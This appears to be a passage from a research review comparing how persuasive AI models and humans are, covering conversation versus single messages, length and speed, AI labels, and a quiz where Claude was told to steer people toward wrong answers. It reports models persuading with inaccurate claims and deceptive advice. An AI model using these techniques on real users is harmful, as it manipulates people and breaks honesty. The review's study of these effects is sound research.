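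The new wording is better, but much of the coverage came before it. Clark used the headline "AI can decisively out-persuade humans" and mentioned only in the text that the contest was in writing. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) also omitted the format from its headline. Even after the revision, Tadepalli (2026) concluded in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the best AIs now out-persuade "the best humans we can find", and described the canvassers as political, although they came from a fundraising firm. Canvassers with years of experience changing voters' minds might have done better on these issues than the fundraisers did.

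Published criticism has mostly accepted the result but questioned whether it applies outside the study. Tadepalli doubts that success in a study carries over to the real world. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The persuadees in this study had agreed to take part for pay, so neither the human nor the AI persuaders had to get their attention first.

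In the criticism most relevant to the choice of humans, Linch distinguishes the typical professional from the best people alive at a particular kind of persuasion, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed professional canvassers and champion debaters at a task new to both groups, but this provides little evidence about the very best persuaders. Those people may also owe much of their success to fame, delivery and personal relationships, none of which they could use in an anonymous text chat.

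## Conversation compared with a single message

Most of the trials that found models and people about equally persuasive tested single messages, while those that most clearly favored models used live chats. The format may explain part of this pattern, because a persuader in a conversation can do things that the writer of a single message can't.

Someone who writes 200 words in favor of raising the state pension age has to guess the reader's objections. If each reader has one of five equally common objections and the text has room to answer two, three readers in five won't see an answer to theirs. In a conversation, the persuader can ask what the objection is, answer it, and choose the next argument based on the reply. A conversation may also hold people's attention for longer, since each message invites a reply.

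Results from static messages may not carry over to conversation. In the trial of 24 models' messages, the small model Qwen1.5-7B was not significantly less persuasive than the largest models. But when Hackenburg and colleagues had models hold conversations, Qwen1.5-7B moved people by 5.4 percentage points and GPT-4o moved them by 8.4. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different issues, countries and versions of the small model. Still, it suggests that conversation can reveal differences in ability that don't show up in a short text.

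### The same model in both formats

The conversation results come from the three British experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also tested personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues count 76,977 participants, but many people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 different people. Across the experiments, 19 models argued for 707 political stances.

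Most persuadees had a conversation of two to ten turns. A smaller group read a single message of about 200 words instead, written by GPT-4o in the first experiment (about 1,500 readers) and by GPT-4.5 in the third (about 900).

| Model | Effect of the message (pp) | What conversation added (pp) | 95% interval for the addition | Increase stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 | 41% |
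| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 | 52% |

The 41% doesn't match the other figures in its row, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. The discrepancy matters little, because the interval for GPT-4o's gain runs from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the message's effect. Both intervals are well above zero, so this is strong evidence that these models persuade better in conversation than with a 200-word message.

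The comparison is weaker evidence that the back-and-forth itself helps. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, whereas a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. The people being persuaded could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, so the extra time partly reflects how well the conversation held their attention. But a longer message might have closed some of the gap in persuasion.

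The instructions also differed. In conversations, the model followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random, while for the static message it had only a general instruction to persuade. Some strategies did better than a general instruction and others did worse, so their average effect was probably close to that of the general instruction. However, the experiments didn't test a static message written with the best strategy, so the results don't show how much more persuasive the best conversation is than the best static message.

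Conversation does not make up for a weak model. Six of the smaller models moved people less in conversation than GPT-4o did with a single 200-word message. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

These experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show that GPT-4o is better at conversation than a person. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. This prediction went untested until the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers.

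### What prompting and training added

Supplying facts and evidence, the best of the eight strategies, moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may suit people better than AI, for example because listeners find a model less empathetic.

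The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. In the second, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the Llama models' average of 7.3, but only about 0.6 points to commercial models such as GPT-4.5. The largest gain from this kind of training was 51%.

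OpenAI's own training changed the persuasiveness of its models more than the researchers' training did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That difference is about as large as the difference between a single message and a conversation, so any claim about how GPT-4o compares with people needs to specify the version.

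With the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the effect reached 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Coached debaters achieved 9.7 points in 2026. The 6-point difference from the debaters' result doesn't measure AI's advantage, because the debaters tried to persuade different people and argued about a much smaller set of issues, which they chose themselves.

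These gains came with lower accuracy. GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all the models' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were rated this way, compared with 78% when it followed other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

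But false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. One group talked to a Llama model told to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts and evidence. Fabrication did seem to help in Anthropic's test of written arguments, but none of the other three prompts there asked mainly for facts, so permission to invent evidence may have helped simply because the model then included more evidence.

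### Whether a static text can do as well

Other researchers have compared the two formats and found no clear difference. In a review of earlier work, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that several exchanges generally persuade better than one, but that static text can be similarly effective if people engage with it more. It attributes this point to research led by Sacha Altay.

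*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest test of whether conversation persuades better than a single message. Some participants saw a full list of common objections to genetically modified food, with a rebuttal to each. Others used a simple chatbot in which they selected the arguments most relevant to them. Both groups became much more positive about modified food than a control group, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

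The chatbot's menu let people go straight to their own objection, but the chatbot couldn't respond to an unexpected one or rephrase an argument that had failed. The list also contained every rebuttal, whereas a 200-word message has room for only a few. So the experiment suggests that a thorough text can match a limited kind of interaction, but it doesn't show that a text can match a conversation with a current language model, or that reading time makes the difference.

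*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to that test. Americans with a view on reducing immigration talked to GPT-4o, talked to another participant, or read a text. Each conversation or text was meant to move them toward the middle of a seven-point scale. The human persuaders disagreed with their partners at the start and earned a $1 bonus if they changed their partner's opinion. The text was the same list of arguments that Walter gave to the human persuaders and GPT-4o, so all three groups got arguments from the same pool.

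People's distance from the middle fell by roughly 10 percentage points in each group, with no significant differences between groups. But each group had only about 280 people being persuaded, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. If the standard deviation was 15 points on a 0–100 scale after adjusting for people's starting views, that difference is 3.5 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as GPT-4o's in the British experiments.

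The 10-point fall may also overstate how persuasive any of the three was. Walter excluded people who started in the middle, and some of the rest would have moved toward the middle anyway. This experiment had no control group to measure that movement.

Besides the two kinds of single message already described, Argyle and colleagues tested two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 argued directly for a position. In the other, it conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds. All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither conversation clearly beat the generic message, although the researchers had predicted that the interview would work best and the generic message worst.

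This result is probably consistent with the British one. The researchers in the British study say they could have detected a difference of 2 points, but if a message moves people by only 2.5 points, a gain of 41–52% is 1.0 to 1.3 points, which they would probably have missed. The interview also did poorly, which fits the British experiments, where deep canvassing, a similar technique, did worse than simply trying to persuade.

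Neither Altay and colleagues nor Walter found a benefit from conversation when they held the arguments constant across formats. Hackenburg and colleagues did find one, but they let the model add arguments as the conversation went on. Much of the benefit plausibly comes from the extra material a conversation delivers rather than from the exchange itself. If so, a well-made nine-minute text might be about as persuasive as a nine-minute chat, provided people read it to the end. For a campaign that is a big condition, and the chat might still be the better choice because it keeps people engaged.

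### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

The most prominent study of AI conversations in elections is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

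In the US experiment, as Brewminate describes it, about 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale a few months before the vote. They also wrote an explanation of their preference, which the chatbot received. They then chatted for about six minutes with a pro-Trump or pro-Harris model. They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the model didn't benefit from passing as a neutral source.

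The conversations significantly changed which candidate people preferred. They also strengthened the support of people who already favored the model's candidate. Lin and colleagues describe the effects on candidate preference as larger than those typically seen with traditional video advertisements.

The word "typically" matters here because the figures for advertisements come from other studies. Simon reports that the conversations had a stronger effect than video ads, which could give the impression that the two were tested against each other. The ads reached different voters in different races, which could explain part of the gap. For example, any persuader would look more effective in a race with many undecided voters.

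Even a direct comparison between an AI conversation and a human-made advertisement can't show whether the AI is the better persuader, because the two also differ in format. Suppose the advertisement moves people by 2 points and the AI conversation by 5. If a human volunteer would also have moved them by 5 in a conversation, the whole 3-point lead comes from the format and the AI is no better than a person. But the lead would come entirely from the AI if an AI-made advertisement would also have moved them by 5.

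Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a campaign video within one experiment, which avoided the first problem but not the second. Their result is good evidence that a campaign could gain by switching from videos to chatbots, but not that it would gain more from chatbots than from volunteers chatting with people.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

Separating the effect of the persuader from the effect of the format requires four groups, with people and models each using both conversations and single messages. The table lists each of the main studies in every cell for which it measured an effect on readers or conversation partners.

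| | Static message | Interactive format |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | Anthropic's 2024 test; Bai and colleagues; Goldstein and colleagues; the trial with political consultants; Chen and colleagues (video); Walter | Salvi and colleagues; the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers; Walter |
| AI persuader | Anthropic's 2024 test; Bai and colleagues; Goldstein and colleagues; the trial with political consultants; the 24-model trial; Argyle and colleagues; Hackenburg and colleagues (*Levers*) | Salvi and colleagues; the 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers; Chen and colleagues; Walter; Argyle and colleagues; Hackenburg and colleagues (*Levers*); Lin and colleagues |

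Researchers have run the fewest studies on persuasion by humans in conversation, probably because these studies are the most expensive. Much of the evidence on AI conversation therefore lacks a comparison with human conversation.

None of these studies fills all four cells, although that is what it would take to find out whether models gain more from conversation than people do. The quantity of interest is:

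(AI conversation − AI message) − (human conversation − human message)

In the British experiments, language models moved people about 3 to 3.6 points more in conversation than with a single message. There is no good estimate of the same gain for human persuaders. Lay writers' messages moved readers by about 2.7 points in Bai and colleagues' trials, and random laypeople moved their partners by 4.7 points in the 2026 chats, but the 2-point difference also reflects a change of country, issues and incentives. Of these researchers, only Walter tested human messages and human conversations side by side, and his sample was too small to rule out a 2-point gain from conversation.

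If people gain little from typed conversation, the format could explain much of why models are about as persuasive as human writers but more persuasive than human chat partners. If people also gain 3 points, the models' lead in conversation must come from something else, such as the better models in the more recent studies. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having the same people and the same model each write messages and hold conversations on the same issues.

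## Why the models gain more: text volume, speed and less arguing back

In the 2026 contests, the AI wrote far more than the people it competed against. Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write it. The AI averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Over six replies, the debater wrote about 320 words and the AI 1,760. The AI's lead could therefore come from better arguments or from writing more text faster. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by slowing the AI down.

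### An AI held to human length and speed

In Study 2, some participants talked to a "constrained" AI. It waited for a random delay averaging 92 seconds before each reply and was instructed to write about as much as the debaters had in Study 1. Over 1,396 conversations, it moved people 4.2 percentage points less than the normal AI (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

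This is much better evidence of equality than most findings of "no significant difference" in this field. The 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points. That margin is fairly strict, since the coached debaters' own effect was 9.7 points.

The tie is only with the coached debaters, though. The normal AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points in Study 1, so an AI 4.2 points weaker would probably still have beaten them by a point or two, and random laypeople by about 4. On these figures, length and speed account for all of the AI's lead over the coached debaters, about 70% of its lead over the uncoached ones and half of its lead over laypeople. The comparison is rough, because the mix of models differed between studies and the laypeople may have written less than the debaters. But it suggests that the AI also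 argued better than an ordinary person would with the same amount of text.

Getting the AI to write short messages took some care, because models follow word limits only loosely. Some regularly wrote more than the researchers asked for, and others wrote less. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

next target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the intended average length at the end of the study, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. Suppose E is 51 words and M is 61 words halfway through the planned conversations. The first half contributes 0.5 × 61 = 30.5 words to the final average, so the second half has to contribute the other 20.5. The next target is 20.5 ÷ 0.5, or 41 words.

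The correction has to start early, because a model that had averaged 61 words over 90% of its conversations would need a target of −39 words for the rest. The method also matches only the average, so some persuadees got longer messages than others. The constrained AI averaged 55 words per message, slightly fewer than the coached debaters' 59, and was still slightly faster than the debaters, who took 110 seconds.

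### What else the constraint changed

The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. A long reply has room for more arguments. A fast reply may keep people interested, or leave them less time to think of objections. Two more groups would help separate these explanations, one with an AI that wrote 294 words after a 95-second wait and one with an AI that wrote 54 words immediately. If the slow AI with long replies were as persuasive as the normal one, the amount of text would be the likely reason for the normal AI's lead.

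Speed may matter less than it appears. At a typical reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes more than a minute to read. People who talked to the normal AI therefore spent much of their time reading, while those who talked to the constrained AI spent much of theirs waiting for replies.

The people being persuaded also rated their partners on 0–100 scales. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. It lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being understood by only about half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the constraint mainly reduced the information people received. That is plausible, but people gave these ratings after the conversation, and some may have rated the arguments as weak because they hadn't changed their minds.

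People rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like, so the experiment changed what they thought of their partner as well as how much they had to read. That could matter if people respond differently to a person than to a machine.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of fact-checkable claims it makes. They used software to extract such claims from the persuaders' messages and check them by searching the web. The normal AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

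The researchers then plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The number of claims was on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling corresponds to the same gain in persuasion along the line. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, went with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling.

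Other results support the same explanation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. How much conviction the language conveyed did not explain the AI's lead in 2026. The number of claims had also predicted persuasion in the 2025 British experiments, for which Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 claims.

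More claims could help for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The data don't show which of these explanations apply.

### Why the fit doesn't prove that claims persuade

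The R² of 0.89 is high partly because it describes averages, and averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose single conversations within a condition vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the condition averages with one of 3. Differences between conditions then make up 9/(225 + 9), or about 4%, of all the variation. The number of claims could explain 89% of that 4% and still explain very little about why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

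The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random. Persuaders who made more claims probably differed in other ways, such as writing more or knowing the issue better. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a persuadee who finds the conversation interesting may stay for more turns, which leaves time for more claims. The constrained AI is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random. But besides making 12 claims instead of 37, it wrote shorter messages, replied more slowly and seemed more human, and any of these other differences could have reduced persuasion.

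The coached debaters don't fit the explanation neatly either. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, it should have beaten the debaters by more than 3 points. Either each of the debaters' claims persuaded more than each of the AI's, or the debaters were also doing something else that persuaded people.

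Hackenburg and colleagues also compared humans with AI after adjusting for the number of claims. The humans were 0.9 points behind (interval −3.0 to +1.1) when the comparison excluded the constrained AI, and 1.4 points ahead (−0.1 to +3.0) when it was included. Neither difference was significant, and both are much smaller than the unadjusted gap. The number of claims, or something correlated with it, therefore probably accounts for much of the AI's lead, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it accounts for all of the lead.

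### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Counting only the accurate claims lowered the R² from 0.89 to 0.75, but the fit should have improved if only true claims persuaded people. The difference is weak evidence by itself, because 13 data points are too few to estimate an R² precisely. A rough 95% interval for the higher figure is 0.67 to 0.97.

The persuadees' own ratings are more informative. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. People apparently couldn't tell true claims from false ones, at least during a chat.

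As in the earlier test of a Llama model that made things up, false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, but no better. A persuader who makes many claims quickly therefore loses little persuasiveness by being careless about accuracy. Some models in the 2026 contests were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate, so writing a lot doesn't inevitably lead to carelessness.

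### When the model writes less

The GPT-4 debates show that a model can persuade better than people without writing more. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, and the people it debated wrote more than it did. The stages also had fixed lengths, so replying instantly gave it little advantage. Personalized GPT-4 still had 81.2% higher odds of winning agreement than a human debater.

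That figure probably overstates GPT-4's lead, and the opponents were ordinary Prolific participants. Outperforming such people with text of human length is consistent with the 2026 results, in which the constrained AI would probably have beaten laypeople but only tied with coached debaters.

Two dense sentences can also contain as many checkable claims as a long anecdote. According to Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning and factual knowledge, while people told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent.

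The kind of information may matter as well as the amount. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders and made more arguments, though the humans were better at asking questions. But one of the main reasons GPT-4 succeeded was that it gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy or universities to attend. A person would struggle to match that help from memory, even with unlimited time to type.

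### Do people argue less with an AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, fast replies may also have given people less chance to question what they were reading. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes another reason people might argue less, unrelated to length or speed. In experiments he ran with a co-author, people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI.

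Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both groups and tried to move people toward the opposite of their initial view. Because the persuader was the same, any difference between the groups came from whether people believed it was a chatbot or a person.

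People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often, using fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. Arguing also makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue miss that reinforcement.

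The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage. This last result suggests that a general trust in machines doesn't explain the advantage, because such trust should help a written message as much as a chat.

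This result may not apply to other topics, because few people care much about when to exercise and they may give up an argument about it more easily than one about immigration. The supposed human was also a language model. If its replies seemed oddly polished for a fellow participant, some people may have become suspicious and argued more, which would exaggerate the difference.

Other experiments on beliefs about the persuader have had different results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. An experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarized in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations reduced belief whether people thought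 their partner was a person or an AI. Perhaps arguing back less matters more for questions of taste, where people have to come up with their own reasons, than for questions of fact, but this is a guess because the studies differed in many other ways.

### What people believed in the GPT-4 debates

In most head-to-head studies, persuadees don't know whether their partner is a person or an AI, but they can guess. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to guess after each debate. About three in four people who had debated GPT-4 correctly said that it was an AI. Those who had debated a person were right only 52% of the time, no better than chance.

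People who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with it (interval 3.0% to 83.3%). Tomaino's account predicts this, but it is only a correlation. People may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have concluded from the quality of the arguments that their opponent was a machine.

Even if the belief caused the whole difference, it couldn't explain much of GPT-4's lead. About 75% of GPT-4's opponents thought they were facing an AI, compared with 48% of the people who debated humans. If the belief raises the odds by 37.4%, a gap of 27 percentage points in how many people held it would raise the average odds by only about 9%. Salvi and colleagues found a similar reduction when they adjusted for the belief, with personalized GPT-4's advantage falling from 81.2% to 70.2%. But if good arguments led people to suspect an AI, the adjustment also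 removes some of the effect of the arguments.

People in these debates were also trying to persuade their opponent, which reduced the AI's advantage in Tomaino's experiments. The persuadees in the 2026 contests had no such goal. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 294 words in under a second strongly suggests an AI. Some of the normal AI's 4.2-point lead over its slower, more human-seeming version could therefore come from people arguing with it less. Telling persuadees at random that their partner was a person or an AI, for both versions, would test this.

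### Labels on messages and chatbots

If beliefs about the source mattered a great deal, an AI label should change how well a message persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message, but it was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled.

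On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the interval ran from −2.89 to +0.80. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (−1.73 to +1.96). These intervals exclude a large penalty for the AI label, but not one of 2 points. The penalty may be larger among older people, since older participants' support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

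That result, from one-way messages, is consistent with Tomaino's, since he also found no advantage for AI in that format. It is harder to reconcile with research by Tormala and Lu, described by Stanford University (2025). They found that people are more receptive to a message opposing their views when they think it comes from an AI, which they see as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. But people may be more willing to hear an argument without being more likely to accept it.

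An AI label can also lower people's opinion of the writer, evidently without making the writing less effective. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

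Two newer studies tested labels in live chats. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with one. The 90% interval for the label's effect ran from −1.97 to +2.08 points, and a pre-planned equivalence test ruled out effects above 3.7 points. Nearly everyone remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce persuasion.

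*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels, including "This chatbot is AI, not human", on a model that told people they were right in a personal dispute. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence over them. But people have little reason to argue with a partner who agrees with them, so this is a weak test of Tomaino's explanation.

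Both studies measure the effect of labelling the AI, but neither shows what would happen if people mistook it for a person, because someone using a chatbot probably knows what it is with or without a label. Overall, the research suggests that believing a persuader is an AI sometimes makes it more persuasive and sometimes less, usually by a small amount. There is much stronger evidence that the amount of text and the speed of the replies help explain the AI's lead over experts.

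### Whether slowing the AI down is fair

Whether the AI's tie with the coached debaters or its 4.1-point lead over them is the more useful result depends on the question. The constrained contest is more useful for judging whether a model finds better arguments than a skilled person, because a persuader who says five times as much has an obvious advantage.

Even that contest wasn't fully equal, because the debaters had preparation and coaching, while the AI had to fit its information-based strategy into about 55 words. A strategy designed for short messages might have done better, so the tie may understate how well a model can argue in messages of human length.

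The constraint removes an advantage that a model would have if a campaign used it to replace volunteers. A campaign has no reason to make its model wait 92 seconds. At the debaters' pace of about 34 words a minute, a person would need almost nine minutes to write a 294-word reply, and few people would wait that long for one.

But the size of the real advantage depends on the setting. Volunteers who could paste in prepared paragraphs might make up some of the difference. A 294-word reply might look like spam in a text-message conversation, so the constrained AI may be a better guide to how a model would do there. Even so, a model can hold thousands of slow conversations at once, an advantage that the experiment left out, while each debater could hold only one.

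## How results change with the topic and with prior opinion

The contests in which AI beat the debaters, and in which slowing it down removed its lead, were all about British policy. Other subjects may require different knowledge of the persuader, and the person being persuaded may have more or less room to change their mind.

The topics in this research fall into four broad kinds. Some are questions with a right answer, such as which ship Darwin sailed on. Others are matters of low-stakes opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The third kind is contested policies, such as keeping the monarchy, on which people may have held their views for years. The fourth is health advice and stories meant to change what people do, for example by encouraging vaccination.

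Knowledge helps a persuader on questions with a right answer, because a specific detail can win over someone who doesn't know the answer. Facts matter on policy too, but two people can agree on all the facts about the monarchy and still disagree about keeping it. People with firm views have also heard many of the arguments and have replies ready. If their views barely change no matter who is arguing, good and poor persuaders get similar results. Low-stakes opinions, like many of those in Anthropic's 2024 test, can also hide a difference in skill, because even a mediocre argument may change them.

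### A quiz with true and false advice

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with a right answer. In February 2025, the researchers recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific for a live quiz. Some quiz takers answered alone, and the others discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 350 people faced each kind of persuader.

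The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one (was *1984* by Orwell or Orchard?) and some were about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker toward the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders could see the right answer or, for questions about the future, the recent trend. Each pair had two to three minutes per question.

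Every participant earned £5. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders, about one in seven, earned another £10, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those who faced a persuader. Quiz takers therefore had a reason to resist bad advice. The human persuaders resembled the random laypeople in the 2026 contests, who competed for a similar bonus.

The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker gave the answer the persuader wanted.

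| Persuader's task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Humans | Claude's lead (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 | 4.7 to 10.6 |
| Steer toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 | 0.8 to 6.1 |
| Steer toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 | 5.9 to 14.8 |

Compliance overstates the effect of truthful advice, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without it. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Truthful advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points if it came from Claude and 7.8 if it came from a human. Deceptive advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice as much as deceptive advice from a human did.

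Claude's lead over humans seems three times as large for deception as for truth, but most of that difference may be a ceiling effect. When people choose the right answer 85% of the time with a human's help, a better persuader can raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points. Odds ratios are less sensitive to this limit. Multiplying the odds of success by 1.6 raises a success rate of 35% to 46%, but one of 85% only to 90%. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out the questions that nearly everyone got right without help, Claude's odds of success were 1.54 times the humans' for truthful advice and 1.64 times for deceptive advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders with both kinds of advice, but weak evidence that its advantage was larger for deception.

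### Why the title changed from "are" to "when"

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that AI was already more persuasive than people offered real-money bonuses. In 2026, they retitled it *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The results for Claude stayed the same, but results from a second model and a closer look at the ten rounds narrowed the conclusion.

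The follow-up experiment tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, on 374 new quiz takers. On the trivia and invented-answer questions that both experiments used, DeepSeek steered people to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Claude and 28.2% for humans. DeepSeek did not significantly outperform humans at truthful persuasion. The follow-up recruited no new human persuaders, so the comparison between DeepSeek and humans relies on humans from the earlier experiment and is not randomized.

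Claude's advantage over the humans also shrank during the quiz, by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. The humans' compliance rate hardly changed. If the quiz had ended after three questions, Claude's average lead would have been about 12 points.

The revised paper attributes the decline to deception. People complied with Claude's false advice less often as the quiz went on, but their compliance with its truthful advice held steady. People who had resisted one of Claude's false claims were also less likely to comply later, which did not happen with human persuaders. Claude's deception may have been easier to detect than the humans' because Claude repeated itself more. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repeated turns of phrase or sentence patterns per conversation with Claude, compared with 3.1 with the humans.

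The researchers also changed their explanation for Claude's success. In the first version, they suggested that its longer and more complex messages might signal expertise. In the revision, they put more weight on "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total conviction. Claude used more of these than the humans did, and humans used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference occurs through a third factor, maximizers accounted for a significant part of Claude's lead. Message length did too when tested alone, but not when several features were tested together.

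This is fairly weak evidence that sounding certain persuades people. Nobody randomly assigned the wording, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis. The measure also relies on a list of eight words that leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published examples. Claude's messages averaged 29 words to the humans' 13, which gave it more space to make a case.

In the 2026 policy contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer maximizers than the humans and still won. Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where someone who doesn't know the answer might reasonably take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but confidence is less useful for deciding whether to raise the pension age.

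### Advisors who are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an advisor builds up a track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those again.

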